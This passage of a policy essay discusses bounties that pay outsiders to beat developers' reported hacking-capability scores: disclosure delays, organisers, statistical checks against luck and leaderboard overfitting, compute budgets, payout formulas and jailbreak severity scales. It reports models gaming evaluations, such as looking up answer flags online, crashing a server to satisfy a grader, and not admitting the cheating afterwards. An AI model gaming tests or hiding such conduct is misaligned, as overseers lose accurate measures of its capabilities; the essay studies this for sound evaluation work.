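The new score and the method need separate rules. The organiser should publish the score after a short delay, perhaps 30 days, whether or not the developer is ready. Attackers can infer from the score alone that a better method exists and is worth looking for, so the developer should have some time to tighten its monitoring. Without a fixed limit, though, the same reasoning would justify keeping almost any bad result secret.

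The organiser can hold back the method for longer than the score. It could release the method once doing so would add little to the tools already in circulation, and permanently withhold any part that gives usable instructions for causing harm. A scaffold that finds software flaws may be useful to defenders, so the organiser could give it to trusted security teams first. Once the score is published, the winner should be free to name the prize and describe the work in general terms.

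#### Warning other developers

If a scaffold raises one model's score by 18 tasks, competitors' reported scores may be too low as well. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has an agreement that lets members including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind share such information. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would like companies to use it much more and to publish how often they do.

Some developers may not respond to reported findings. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak, attaching screenshots that included redacted evidence of chemical weapon instructions, and received only an automated reply. An organiser should therefore arrange a named contact at each company before the contest opens.

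A scaffold that makes a model better at hacking may also make it a better product. A developer might therefore object to its competitors getting the scaffold, and sharing it widely would speed up the progress that the bounty is supposed to monitor. The organiser could give the scaffold only to the staff who run safety tests, or run it on the competitors' models itself and send each company its own result.

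#### Reconsidering the release

A win would achieve little if the developer could accept the higher score and change nothing. The rules should require the developer to commit beforehand to stating publicly, by a fixed date, whether the new score crosses any of its danger thresholds and whether it would have chosen different safeguards had it known the score. This would not force the developer to withdraw the model. A rise from 40 to 58 tasks may leave it well short of a threshold. But if the system card's argument that the model was safe to release relied on the score of 40, the developer would have to replace that argument or change the safeguards.

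This promise should come before anyone wins, because a developer facing a bad result has commercial reasons to play it down and may have legal ones too. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who warn that companies may avoid documenting their models' risks because injured people could later use the record to show negligence.

### Who should run the bounty

| Organiser | Conflict of interest | Access to the model | Grounds for trust |
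|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Judges evidence against its own claim | Complete | Weak when it rejects an entry |
| Independent evaluator | May depend on developers for work, or have produced the baseline | Whatever the developer agrees to | Strong if others fund it |
| Government | May also have power to restrict the model | Often early, by agreement | Depends on the country and its politics |
| Bounty platform | Developers are its customers | None of its own | Experienced with payments, less so with AI |

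Developers have the access to run these bounties and could start immediately, but they are not well suited to judging the results. In the week Fable 5 came out, a well-known jailbreaker, Pliny the Liberator, claimed to have got past its safeguards. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that Anthropic examined the examples and rejected the claim, saying that some of the answers had not come from Fable 5 and the others contained only general information already public. Anthropic may be entirely right, but no independent judge checked its assessment.

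Secrecy makes such decisions harder to assess. The 2026 essay *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* notes that OpenAI's public safety bounty had rewarded only six reports since it began. It calls robust systems the most likely explanation, but adds that outsiders cannot rule out stinginess because OpenAI does not publish what it has rejected or why.

An independent evaluator has less reason to protect the reported score, unless it helped to produce that score, in which case a different evaluator should judge. Even an independent evaluator may have little influence. Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for many leading developers, reports that these developers listen but dispute how serious its findings are and decide for themselves when to act. Levermore doubted that developers would let an outside body control extra access to their models, but under the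 submitted-code design developers would have to trust only the evaluator.

In 2023, Levermore expected governments to have better access than expertise. The British and American institutes have since tested many models, so expertise is now less of a problem than trust. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation evaluates models but cannot restrict them, which would suit it to judging a bounty. But it belongs to the Commerce Department, which suspended Fable 5, and a developer might reasonably fear that a winning entry would lead to another suspension. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, noted in October that the administration had still not published its framework for reviewing models. Until it does, developers cannot know what a higher score would lead to. The British institute has no power to suspend American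 companies' models, and it has already run a bounty for scaffolds.

A platform such as HackerOne is better suited to support a bounty than to judge one, because developers pay for its services and, as Levermore noted, bug-bounty organisers lacked expertise in AI.

The most promising arrangement divides the work. An evaluator that did not help produce the reported score would write the rules and judge the entries, a platform would deal with the entrants, and the developer would supply the model under a contract that it could not cancel during the contest. Entrants would also need somewhere to take complaints. For jailbreak bounties, Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that an independent expert hear appeals and that the developer's senior managers approve any decision to overrule the expert. They also suggest that the developer include each such decision in its published statistics, so that overruling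 the expert often would damage its reputation.

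## Checking that a reported score was beaten

Suppose a developer reported that its model completed 24 of 60 hacking tasks, and an entrant's scaffold gets the same model to complete 31. The entrant may have found a better way to use the model, but the seven extra tasks could also come from a bigger budget, luck, or an agent that looked up the answers. The judge has to rule out these other explanations before calling the entry a win.

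### What has to be equal

It is safest for the organiser to run the developer's scaffold and the entrant's side by side, because published scores often leave out details that affect the result. One model name can also cover versions that perform differently. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave AISI two versions of Claude Mythos Preview, and only the newer one completed both of the institute's simulated network attacks. The rules should therefore name an exact version and cover any second model that the scaffold calls, such as the one that wrote plans for Palisade's InterCode agent.

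The two scaffolds also need to be compared on the same tasks with the same grader. Changing the grader can raise a score by itself, as happened with Google's better detector of memory errors, so an organiser that improves the grader has to regrade the baseline too.

Differences in tools are easy to miss. CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, had been giving models internet access on a well-known bug-fixing test, while other evaluators had not. It discovered the difference only by reading transcripts the others had posted. For hacking tests, CAISI now lets models install software packages and visit a short list of approved websites. An organiser could adopt that rule for both scaffolds.

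The simplest way to equalise human help between entrants and the developer's own testers is to ban it once a run has started. The ban is automatic if entrants submit code. If a bounty instead tests what a person and a model can do together, the testers need a comparable person with comparable time.

### Attempts and budgets

A model that solves a task 10% of the time will solve it at least once in ten independent tries 65% of the time, since the chance of ten failures in a row is 0.9 multiplied by itself ten times, or 35%. More tries can turn even a very unreliable skill into a likely success:

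| Chance of success per try | At least one success in 3 tries | In 10 tries | In 100 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3% | 10% | 63% |
| 10% | 27% | 65% | Over 99.9% |
| 30% | 66% | 97% | Over 99.9% |

Counting the best of several tries at each task is enough to beat a reported score without improving anything. If the model in the 60-task test solves 20 tasks 90% of the time, another 20 tasks 30% of the time, and the rest never, it averages 24 with one try at each task and 33 with three. An entrant could then easily get past 31 by running the developer's own scaffold three times and counting every task it solved at least once.

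Longer runs also raise scores. In *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a March 2026 study by AISI and Irregular, models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the token limit rose from 10 million to 50 million. Each doubling of the limit added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. AISI warns that a model scoring 5% at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million, which could take it over a danger threshold.

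The token limit matters most for long tasks. AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates that a leading model with a budget of 2.5 million tokens has an 80% chance of completing a hacking task that takes a human roughly 2 hours. With 50 million tokens, it has the same chance on a task that takes a human roughly 14 hours. One simulated attack would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model AISI tested could finish it with less than 30 million tokens.

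The gains from a larger token budget vary by model and task. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) found that a much larger budget hardly helped one model on Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges, but *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found that success on Cybench rose with spending. In McFadyen and colleagues' tests, extra tokens helped a lot in hacking and mathematics but much less in some other subjects. An organiser therefore can't apply a standard correction for budget and has to measure the effect for the model and tasks in the contest.

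#### Stating the budget

A score without a budget "measures the budget as much as the model", as *CT0* (2026) puts it. Each entry should therefore include either a score at a stated budget or a curve showing how the score rises with the budget.

The organiser can get most of that curve from a single set of long runs. *Beyond Success Rate* took finished runs and counted only the successes the agent achieved before spending $0.80. This is cheaper than running everything again at each budget, and because every budget is scored on the same runs, chance differences between runs don't affect the comparison. The method may slightly understate what an agent can do on a small budget, because an agent that knows it has little to spend might choose a quicker approach.

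The budget should cover everything used on a task, including failed tries and calls to other models. Entrants could then decide whether to use it on one long run or several short ones. The better choice depends on the task. McFadyen and colleagues found that separate tries helped most on questions the model could answer without tools, and least on tasks where it had to work in a persistent computer environment.

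The rules must also state whether the agent learns that an answer was wrong. When agents failed a task, *CyberGym-E2E* (2026) gave them a summary of the failed run, some targeted feedback and a fresh start, which raised success rates by 5 to 7 percentage points. Real hackers can often tell whether they have broken in. But someone with ten recipes for a pathogen has no easy way to find out which one works, so a biology test should not give credit for one right answer among ten.

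#### Should a win bought with computing count?

Expensive wins should count, because attackers can spend money too. At AISI's limit of 50 million tokens, the average run cost about $10 and the most expensive cost less than $60. Ten tries at one target would cost about $100, which almost any criminal could afford. If a developer missed a dangerous skill because it stopped testing before spending that much, its reported score was misleading.

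How much spending is realistic depends on the attacker. McFadyen and colleagues note that the expensive end of the curve shows what well-resourced groups could achieve, and the cheap end what everyone else could. Irregular measures cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that worked, so a $10 attempt that works one time in ten costs $100 per success. This figure matters more than the success rate for a gang that can try thousands of targets, but it is a poor guide when a failed attempt alerts the victim or wastes months of laboratory work.

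METR suggested in its protocol that the computing budget for each task be at least twice the cost of human labour. A task that takes an expert eight hours at $100 an hour would get at least $1,600, far more than AISI's most expensive run cost. METR saw little point in going much higher, partly because agents at the time made poor use of extra computing. AISI's later results weaken that reason, at least for hacking.

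The organiser can test the developer's own scaffold at higher budgets without a bounty. At $10 a run, five runs of each of the 60 tasks would cost about $3,000. The organiser should do this before the contest opens and publish the curve of score against spending. If the score keeps rising beyond the developer's budget, the developer should correct its reported score, and no entrant should win a prize for that increase. Entrants would then have to beat the curve at a budget the organiser had named in advance. For hacking, the organiser could name two budgets, perhaps $10 and $1,000 per task, to represent a petty criminal and a better-funded group.

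### Winning by luck

Two runs of the same scaffold often give different scores, even with equal budgets. METR found that success could vary a lot between runs with identical agents and prompts.

In the earlier example, the reported score was 24 out of 60, or 40%. Suppose an entrant's scaffold is no better than the developer's, so it has a 40% chance on every task, and that results on different tasks are independent. It will then complete 31 or more tasks about 4.4% of the time. If 20 such entrants each submit once, the chance that at least one reaches 31 is about 60%, so the organiser would more likely than not pay for a scaffold that is no improvement.

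The figure depends on all tasks being equally hard. For the uneven model described earlier, which also averages 24, the chance of reaching 31 is only 0.4%, and the chance that at least one of 20 entrants wins by luck is 7.5%. These chances are lower because the model nearly always solves some tasks and never solves others, so its score varies less between runs. The organiser can find out which case applies by running the developer's scaffold several times.

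The calculation may also understate the problem because it treats 40% as the true success rate, when the developer's 24 may itself come from one unlucky run. If both scaffolds have a true rate of 40% on every task and each runs once, the second will beat the first by seven or more tasks about 11% of the time.

#### A rerun on held-out tasks

To fix this, the organiser uses the first score only to choose which entries to retest. It reruns the best ones on held-out tasks, in the sealed environment described earlier, with a winning margin it set before the contest. It also runs the developer's scaffold on those tasks many times, because the new set may be easier or harder than the old one.

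The table compares three procedures, assuming that the developer's true rate is 40% on both sets and that all tasks are equally hard. The middle column assumes 20 entrants with no real improvement. The last column is for an entrant who has raised the true rate to 50%.

| Procedure | Chance of paying a lucky entrant | Chance that the real improvement passes |
|---|---|---|
| One run, 31 of 60 to win | 60% | 45% |
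| The same, then 31 of 60 again on new tasks | 4% | 20% |
| Best three entries run five times on each of 60 new tasks, 138 of 300 to win | At most 6% | 93%, if it is among the best three |

A single repeat removes most of the lucky winners but also rejects four out of five entrants with a real ten-point improvement. Running each new task five times works much better because luck averages out, so the organiser can set the bar at 46% instead of 52%. This would cost about $9,000 for three finalists at $10 a run.

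The held-out tasks could cost far more than the computing. The British institute expected to pay £3,000 to £15,000 per task in its 2024 bounty, and at that rate 60 new tasks would cost £180,000 to £900,000. An organiser without that money could split the developer's existing tasks, provided they were secret, into one group for qualifying and another for the final. Each group would have fewer tasks, so the organiser would need to run each task more times and would learn less about whether the improvement was general.

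The organiser must also decide in advance how many reruns to allow. Repeating a close test until one side wins makes it more likely that the win is due to luck. METR's protocol lets evaluators repeat the whole test when the result is too uncertain, but requires a statistical correction for having stopped when the answer became clear.

### Learning the test from its scores

One entrant who submits 20 times has as many chances to be lucky as 20 entrants who each submit once. Repeated submissions also lead to overfitting. An entrant who sees a score after each change will keep the changes that raised it, including some that helped only by chance or only on the test's particular tasks. As these changes accumulate, the scaffold's score no longer shows how well it would do on other tasks.

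*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) shows how badly scores can mislead in machine-learning competitions where entrants submit a list of yes-or-no answers and a public leaderboard shows how many are right. An imaginary cheat submits many lists of random answers, keeps those that score better than half, and combines them by majority vote. Each kept list matches the leaderboard's hidden answers slightly more often than chance, so the combined list matches them considerably more often. In the paper's simulation, the leaderboard used 4,000 of the 12,000 answers. The cheat's score on those kept improving with more submissions, but on the other 8,000 it was no better than a coin toss.

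Their solution, the Ladder, limits what entrants learn from each submission. It shows an entrant their new score, rounded, only if it beats their previous best by at least a set margin. Otherwise it shows the previous best again. In a 60-task contest with a margin of five, an entrant whose best was 26 and who then scored 29 would still see 26, but a later score of 34 would appear. Entrants therefore can't use small changes in score, which are mostly luck, to guide their next submission.

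The possible error on an ordinary leaderboard grows with the square root of the number of submissions, but under the Ladder it grows far more slowly, with the cube root of that number's logarithm. The Ladder also resisted the random-answer attack well. When Blum and Hardt applied it to 1,785 real submissions from a photo-rating competition, it produced almost the same ranking as the original leaderboard.

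There was little overfitting in that competition, which suggests that honest entrants may not distort a bounty's results much. The difficulty of separating the leading entries is more worrying. Even with 8,400 test photos, only two of the next nine entries differed significantly from the top one after a correction for multiple comparisons. An elicitation bounty might have only 60 tasks, which would probably make its leading entries even harder to separate.

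With so few tasks, the Ladder's mathematical guarantee is too weak to be useful. For 20 submissions and 60 tasks, the formula allows an error of 37 percentage points, ignoring constants. The Ladder would still reduce what entrants could learn, but it could not replace a rerun on held-out tasks. It also fails if one person opens several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the test data needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts, so vetting entrants' identities helps protect the score as well as the model.

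Under the Ladder, however, an entrant whose idea really does solve two more tasks will see no change in the reported score and may abandon the idea. Full records from the practice tasks described earlier would help such an entrant without revealing anything about the test. METR's guidelines for evaluators also separate practice tasks from test tasks. If an agent does much better on the practice tasks than on the test, METR would take this as a possible sign of overfitting and try a version of the agent less closely fitted to the practice tasks.

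METR did not consider secret test tasks an especially high priority for its own protocol, because it thought a developer wanting a low score could get one without knowing the tasks, simply by making little effort. Bounty entrants want a high score, and knowing the tasks would help them a great deal, so secrecy matters much more in a bounty than in the evaluations METR had in mind.

### Leaked answers, guesses and cheating

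An agent can also reach the right result without the skill the task is supposed to test. In December 2025, CAISI published examples from its own evaluations. OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3 had searched the web for solutions to Cybench challenges and submitted the flags they found. In another case, CAISI had accidentally left a flag in a configuration file, where agents found it.

Guessing flags is common but usually harmless. Every model CAISI checked had tried to guess a Cybench flag at least once, and none had succeeded. However, Palisade's agent guessed some InterCode flags, so an organiser should use long random flags and limit the number of submissions.

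Some shortcuts exploit the grader. CAISI gave GPT-4o the task of taking a server offline by exploiting a particular software flaw. The model instead flooded the server with random data until it stopped responding, and the grader counted this as a success. The server did go offline, which might have satisfied an attacker, but the result was not evidence that the model could exploit the flaw. CAISI revised the instructions to state that such an attempt will count as a failure.

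The way evaluators score cheating can affect a result more than anything an entrant does to the scaffold. METR (2026) estimated the length of software task, in human working time, that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete half the time. The estimate was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure, more than 270 hours if it counted as success, and 71 hours, with enormous uncertainty, if runs with cheating were left out. METR did not consider any of the three a robust measurement. An entrant could appear to beat the reported score by a factor of twenty just because the judge was more lenient than the developer. The judge therefore has to apply the same rule to the developer's scaffold and the entrant's, and should remove successes by cheating from the baseline as well.

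#### How much cheating to expect

The Frontier Hazard Tracker, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, shows how much models differ in how often they cheat. According to Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*, GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs across 25 scenarios, Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1%, Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. If these rates carried over to 60 hacking tasks, Fable would cheat on two or three and Grok on about 30. The real numbers could be quite different, because Gray Swan's scenarios are designed to measure cheating, and not every attempt to cheat succeeds.

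Gray Swan developed 12 of its tests with Nvidia, but the partnership does not seem to have led to favorable results for Nvidia. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that the company's models were among the worst cheaters. Cheating rates also varied widely in a separate test by the Center for AI Safety. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports rates of 11% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 78% for Grok. Opus 5.5's rate on Gray Swan's test was 4.1%, so a model's rate depends on the tasks.

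How often a model cheats can also depend on the scaffold. METR believes that prompts and the exact wording of instructions influence how often models cheat, and a researcher at the Center for AI Safety told IT Brew that an instruction such as "Do your own work" can sometimes help. An entrant's prompt that urges the model to get the flag by any means might encourage cheating, even if the entrant didn't intend it to. The organiser should therefore add its own rules to every scaffold and compare how often the two agents cheat.

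#### Catching it

The organiser cannot rely on a model's own account to reveal cheating. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model tested tried to cheat on hacking tasks. Asking the models afterwards did not reliably reveal the cheating, and their answers described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often did not mention it either. AISI uses an automated monitor to flag suspicious runs and has people review the transcripts before publishing a score.

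A bounty judge could do the same for every task that the entrant's scaffold solved and the developer's did not. In the 60-task example, that might be ten or fifteen transcripts, few enough for an expert to read in full. CAISI found that its automated reviewers became more reliable when they had the intended solution to compare with. Extra checks that the agent doesn't know about, such as a second copy of the target with a different flag, can catch more.

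Held-out tasks protect against leaked answers and against solutions written into the scaffold, but they don't stop an agent from attacking the grader. An agent that breaks into the scoring system has shown some hacking skill, and the organiser should tell the developer about it. But paying for it would be unwise, because it would give entrants a reason to aim their agents at the organiser's own computers.

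The developer has a reason to call every awkward success cheating. METR foresaw a similar problem, and advised evaluators to change and rerun a task because of a false success only if there was a clear bug or if people now found the task much easier than before. It also asks evaluators to have specific evidence of memorisation, such as a solution copied word for word, and not just an unusually high score, before they exclude a task. A bounty needs the same protection because its entrants are trying to produce unusually high scores.

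## Setting the payout

Entrants will look for whatever the rules pay for, so the choice of payment rule affects what an organiser learns. Suppose a developer reported that its model completes 40% of a set of hacking tasks, and said it would add safeguards at 60%. Three entrants submit one after another, and verified reruns put their scaffolds at 45%, 58% and 62%. The organiser could divide the same $22,000 among them in very different ways:

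| Payment rule | First entrant (45%) | Second entrant (58%) | Third entrant (62%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed prize for reaching 60% | $0 | $0 | $22,000 |
| $1,000 for each point above the previous best | $5,000 | $13,000 | $4,000 |
| Prize for the best entry | $0 | $0 | $22,000 |
| Judged award | Up to the panel | Up to the panel | Up to the panel |
| Pay for hours, if all worked equally long | $7,333 | $7,333 | $7,333 |

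### What each rule rewards

A fixed prize for crossing a danger threshold pays for the result most likely to change a developer's decision. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, reports that all of the Forum's members tie extra safeguards to such thresholds. But the second entrant in the example found most of the improvement and would get nothing for it. Someone stuck at 58% might not bother to submit, and the organiser would never learn that the reported score was 18 points too low. Many thresholds also aren't defined by scores. Anthropic's CB-2 threshold depends on whether a model could substitute for scarce experts, so someone would have to decide before the contest which test result counts as crossing it.

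A prize for the best entry has a fixed cost, but it pays for beating the other entrants, even by a small margin, as when CAI won Palisade's first contest by 30 minutes. People who expect a strong rival to win may stay away, and entrants have a reason to hide their progress until the deadline. The organiser would also need to set a minimum score, or it could reward a winner that fell short of the developer's result.

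Judges can reward things that a score misses, such as a model completing a single alarming task by a route nobody had foreseen. In a report for Rethink Priorities, Levermore suggested a contest judged by a panel of experts as a second choice, with prizes of up to $10,000. Entrants may work on impressing the panel, however, and a dramatic transcript may impress it more than a reliable gain of ten points. Vague criteria also make it hard for entrants to know what their work will earn. To address this, Levermore suggested letting people propose what they would look for and having the organiser commit to a prize before they start.

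Hourly pay, the basis on which Britain's AISI priced the evaluation tasks it bought, removes the entrant's risk and pays for a careful search even if it finds nothing. But it doesn't reward testers for succeeding, or for succeeding quickly. Levermore also worried that salaried testers may go easy on their employer or their colleagues' work, and Adam Gleave told him that avoiding such incentives was among the biggest advantages of bounties. An outside tester who hopes the developer will renew an hourly contract has a weaker form of the same problem.

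Payment per unit of improvement is the only one of the five rules that guarantees all three entrants something for what they added. It doesn't require the organiser to guess how far the score can rise, and it gives entrants no reason to stop at a particular number. It is the best starting point for a bounty meant to measure the elicitation gap, though the organiser still has to decide what a unit is.

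### A formula based on the odds

Paying per percentage point would reward a rise from 50% to 51% as much as a rise from 98% to 99%, even though the first barely changes what an attacker can do and the second halves the number of failures. It would also pay the same for a rise from 1% to 2%, which doubles the number of successes a criminal can expect from attacking a thousand targets.

Log-odds give more weight to changes near both ends. The odds of success are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so a score of 60% means odds of 60 to 40, or 1.5. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of that number. Writing p for the score as a fraction:

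f(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

Payment = rate × [f(new score) − f(previous best)]

The first "previous best" is the developer's reported score. Suppose that score is 40%, the rate is $10,000 per unit, and one entrant reaches 60% and then another reaches 75%.

| Score | Odds | Log-odds | Payment for reaching it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% (reported) | 0.67 | −0.405 | None |
| 60% | 1.50 | 0.405 | $8,110 |
| 75% | 3.00 | 1.099 | $6,930 |

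The second entrant has doubled the odds, from 1.5 to 3. Any doubling earns the same $6,930, wherever on the scale it happens.

#### Why splitting a claim earns nothing

The two payments come to $15,040, which is also what a single entrant would have earned by going straight from 40% to 75%. The intermediate score cancels out:

[f(60%) − f(40%)] + [f(75%) − f(60%)] = f(75%) − f(40%)

The total payout is the same for any number of steps. An entrant whose scaffold already reaches 75% and who claims 41%, then 42%, and so on through 35 submissions would still receive $15,040. Splitting the claim would also be risky, because a rival who submitted 70% in the meantime would take most of the money. The safest plan is to submit the whole improvement at once, which is what the organiser wants.

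That argument assumes the organiser measures scores exactly. In practice, entrants could profit from repeated claims, because lucky results raise the previous best while unlucky ones have no effect. If the organiser runs each of 60 equally hard tasks five times, a score near 50% will typically be off by about three points, which is worth about $1,150 under the formula. One solution is to ignore any claim smaller than a quarter of a unit, or about six points in the middle of the scale. Entrants can save up smaller gains until they add up to a valid claim.

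The formula can also be unfair to latecomers. If the organiser keeps the first winner's method secret, the second entrant has to rediscover how to get from 40% to 60% before earning anything. They may do all the work of reaching 75% and receive less than half of the $15,040. Letting vetted entrants see the earlier method would fix this, but more people would have a dangerous scaffold. If the method is too dangerous to share, the organiser could pay a reduced rate for independent rediscovery, since a second team finding the same method is evidence that attackers could find it too. The organiser would need a separate budget for these payments, because the total cost would no longer depend only on the final score.

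#### The ends of the scale

Payouts based on log-odds become unmanageable when scores are near 0% or 100%. On a 60-task test, raising the score from 30 tasks to 31 earns about $670, while raising it from one to two earns about $7,100. Going from zero to one, or from 59 to 60, would earn an infinite amount, because the odds start at zero or end at infinity.

The simplest cap treats every score below 5% as 5% and every score above 95% as 95%. If the reported score is 40%, the organiser would then owe at most $33,500 in total, however many people won.

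It matters that the cap applies to scores, because a cap on each payment would reward entrants for splitting an improvement into several claims, which the formula was designed to prevent. If the organiser limited each payment to $10,000, an entrant who jumped from 40% to 75% would get $10,000, while one who claimed a payment at 60% and another at 75% would get the full $15,040.

Under the cap, however, raising a score from zero to 4% earns nothing. That rise could be the contest's most important discovery, if it means a model now occasionally succeeds at an attack it had always failed. The organiser could run the test many more times and lower the bottom limit, or pay a separate bonus for the first reliable success.

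#### The rate

The rate determines whether the work is worth doing, while the cap limits what the organiser can owe. If an effort like the 500 hours behind CAI raised a model's score from 40% to 75%, someone certain to succeed would earn about $30 an hour at the $10,000 rate, and anyone less certain would expect to earn less. Paying $150 an hour would require a rate of about $50,000, which would raise the organiser's maximum bill to $167,500.

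Bug bounties are a poor guide to the right payout. Levermore cites roughly one participant for every $50 of prize money. At that rate, Palisade's $7,500 contest would have drawn about 150 participants, but only a handful of outside AI teams entered. A newcomer can find a small software bug in an afternoon, whereas an elicitation entry has to beat the best result the developer's own staff could get.

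### Bonuses and what they distort

An organiser might want to pay for things a score does not capture. Three additions are worth considering: a bonus for crossing a danger threshold, more money for cheap methods, and more money for methods that also work on other tasks. Each would make some kind of cheating or wasted effort more attractive.

#### Crossing a threshold

Suppose the organiser adds $20,000 for the first entry to reach 60%. An entrant who gets from 40% to 58% earns $7,280, and the last two points are then worth more than $20,800. Entrants just below the line would resubmit hoping for a lucky run, and most disputes would be about results close to it. The developer would have a strong reason to contest those results, because a score of 60% also commits it to new safeguards.

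Spreading the bonus over a range reduces the problem. If the bonus grew by $2,000 for each percentage point between 55% and 65%, no single task would decide who got most of the money. It would still depend only on the score, so splitting a claim would still earn nothing.

#### Low cost

If a method achieves the same score for a tenth of the money, many more people can afford the attack. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes a precedent for measuring danger by cost, in which FAR.AI compared four leading models by what it would cost an attacker to reliably jailbreak each one into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks.

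An entrant could exploit a rule that pays, say, $2,000 each time someone halves the cost of the previous winning method. They could first submit a deliberately wasteful scaffold that costs $800 per task, then trim it to $100 and collect $6,000 for the three halvings.

A better approach would be to apply the formula separately at two spending limits, such as the $10 and $1,000 per task suggested earlier for hacking. Suppose the developer's scaffold scores 40% at both. An entrant who reaches 60% for $10 has also reached it within the $1,000 limit, and so earns $8,110 twice. An entrant whose method needs the larger budget earns $8,110 once and can earn the other $8,110 by getting the cost down to $10, so there is no gain in submitting a wasteful version first. Entrants would still tune their scaffolds to cost just under $10, and a method costing $11 would earn nothing extra for being cheap.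 Token prices would also have to stay fixed during the contest, because a discount from the developer could otherwise bring an expensive method under the $10 limit.

#### Working on other tasks

A scaffold that helps on unfamiliar tasks is better evidence of what the model can do than one that suits a single test. The organiser could run each winning scaffold on a second set of tasks and pay half the usual rate for any improvement there. A rise from 30% to 40% on the second set would add about $2,210 to the payout.

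Some bounty schemes already take breadth into account. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* describes a 0-to-10 score based on how many models and vendors a jailbreak affects, how many subjects it works on, and how dangerous the resulting answers are.

In an elicitation bounty, this bonus would favour general improvements, such as better memory or error handling, over the specialist knowledge that a real attacker might bring. More seriously, paying extra for a method that works on several developers' models would encourage people to build the scaffolds that would do the most damage if leaked. A bonus for performing well on other tasks in the same field, with the same model, carries less of this risk and still discourages entrants from fitting their scaffolds to one test.

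### Severity scales for jailbreaks

An organiser might grade findings on one of two scales that the industry drew up for jailbreaks in 2026, instead of inventing its own bonuses. Both scales cover only hacking. They score how much a jailbreak adds to an attacker's abilities, how widely it works, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find.

Anthropic published an early draft of its Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale when it brought back Claude Fable 5. The Frontier Model Forum released version 1.0 of its Jailbreak Rating Framework in November. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* gives the marks for each part. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the framework before then. Kumari writes in *Explained* that the Forum also plans to test the framework against different jailbreaks.

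| | Anthropic's draft | Frontier Model Forum's framework |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Up to 4, for expert-level output or a large speed-up for experts, with severe consequences if misused | 0 to 3, with 3 if the model performs about as well as it would without safeguards |
| Breadth | 0 if it works on only one vulnerability | 0 for one action or target, 3 for at least two unrelated kinds of attack |
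| Ease of use | Higher if the model does more of the work and the user needs less skill with AI | 0 if an expert must steer it, 3 if a novice can run an automated attack |
| Ease of discovery | 0 if it takes months of specialist work or a trusted reporter keeps it secret, full marks if public | 0 if it needs heavy spending, special access or infrastructure, 3 if anyone can look it up |
| Overall rating | CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical) | Low to critical |

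In Anthropic's draft, the four scores add up to a provisional rating, and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. If capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0, however broad or easy it is. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) gives an example from each end of the scale. A publicly shared prompt that turns off a model's safety behaviour across many kinds of attack is CJS-4, while a prompt that produces a simple database attack found in common tutorials is CJS-0.

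The Forum adds the marks for capability gain and breadth to measure severity, and adds the other two to measure likelihood. Capability gain sets a floor and a ceiling for the rest, so a jailbreak that offers nothing beyond existing tools cannot earn a serious rating by being easy to use. A jailbreak that scores zero may still be harmful, but the developer should deal with it through its ordinary policies.

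#### Gain over what?

Both scales compare a jailbroken model with the tools attackers already have, whereas an elicitation bounty compares a model with its own reported score. These comparisons can lead to opposite conclusions.

The bounty should pay in full even when a publicly available model already scores higher. Suppose an entrant raises a model's score from 40% to 58%, but a rival model that anyone can use already reaches 60%. An attacker gains little, so the capability gain would probably be at or near zero on both jailbreak scales. But the developer still published a score that was 18 points too low, and may do the same with its next model, which could be well ahead of its rivals.

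Conversely, a jailbreak that gave the public all the capabilities of a helpful-only model would get the Forum's top mark of 3 for capability gain if no other tool offered anything similar. But it would earn nothing in an elicitation bounty whose baseline came from that model.

The comparison also changes over time. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) called the choice of baseline an open question for the whole industry. Comparing each model with whatever is already available can hide a steady increase in danger. If five successive models each score six points higher than the best tool available at the time, none adds much alone, but together they raise the score by 30 points. A reported score stays fixed once the developer publishes it, so it is a better baseline for deciding whether the developer's testing was adequate.

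Ease of discovery would be an especially bad basis for payment. Anthropic's draft gives a method zero for discovery if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential, and the maximum score if it is public. That makes sense for deciding how urgently to respond, but if payment depended on this score, an entrant could earn more by posting the method online.

#### What an organiser could keep

The criteria for breadth and ease of use would still help an organiser decide how long to withhold a winning method and whom to warn first. They could also help a panel grade discoveries that do not show up in a score.

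Anthropic's draft also treats the calculated rating as a minimum, which judges may raise but not lower. An elicitation bounty could usefully do the same, guaranteeing the amount the formula gives and letting judges add to it, so that a developer could not reduce a payment by arguing that the finding was unimportant. Anthropic's reasons for raising a rating would need changing, however, because one of them is that the developer has no fix available soon, which is true of almost every newly discovered capability.

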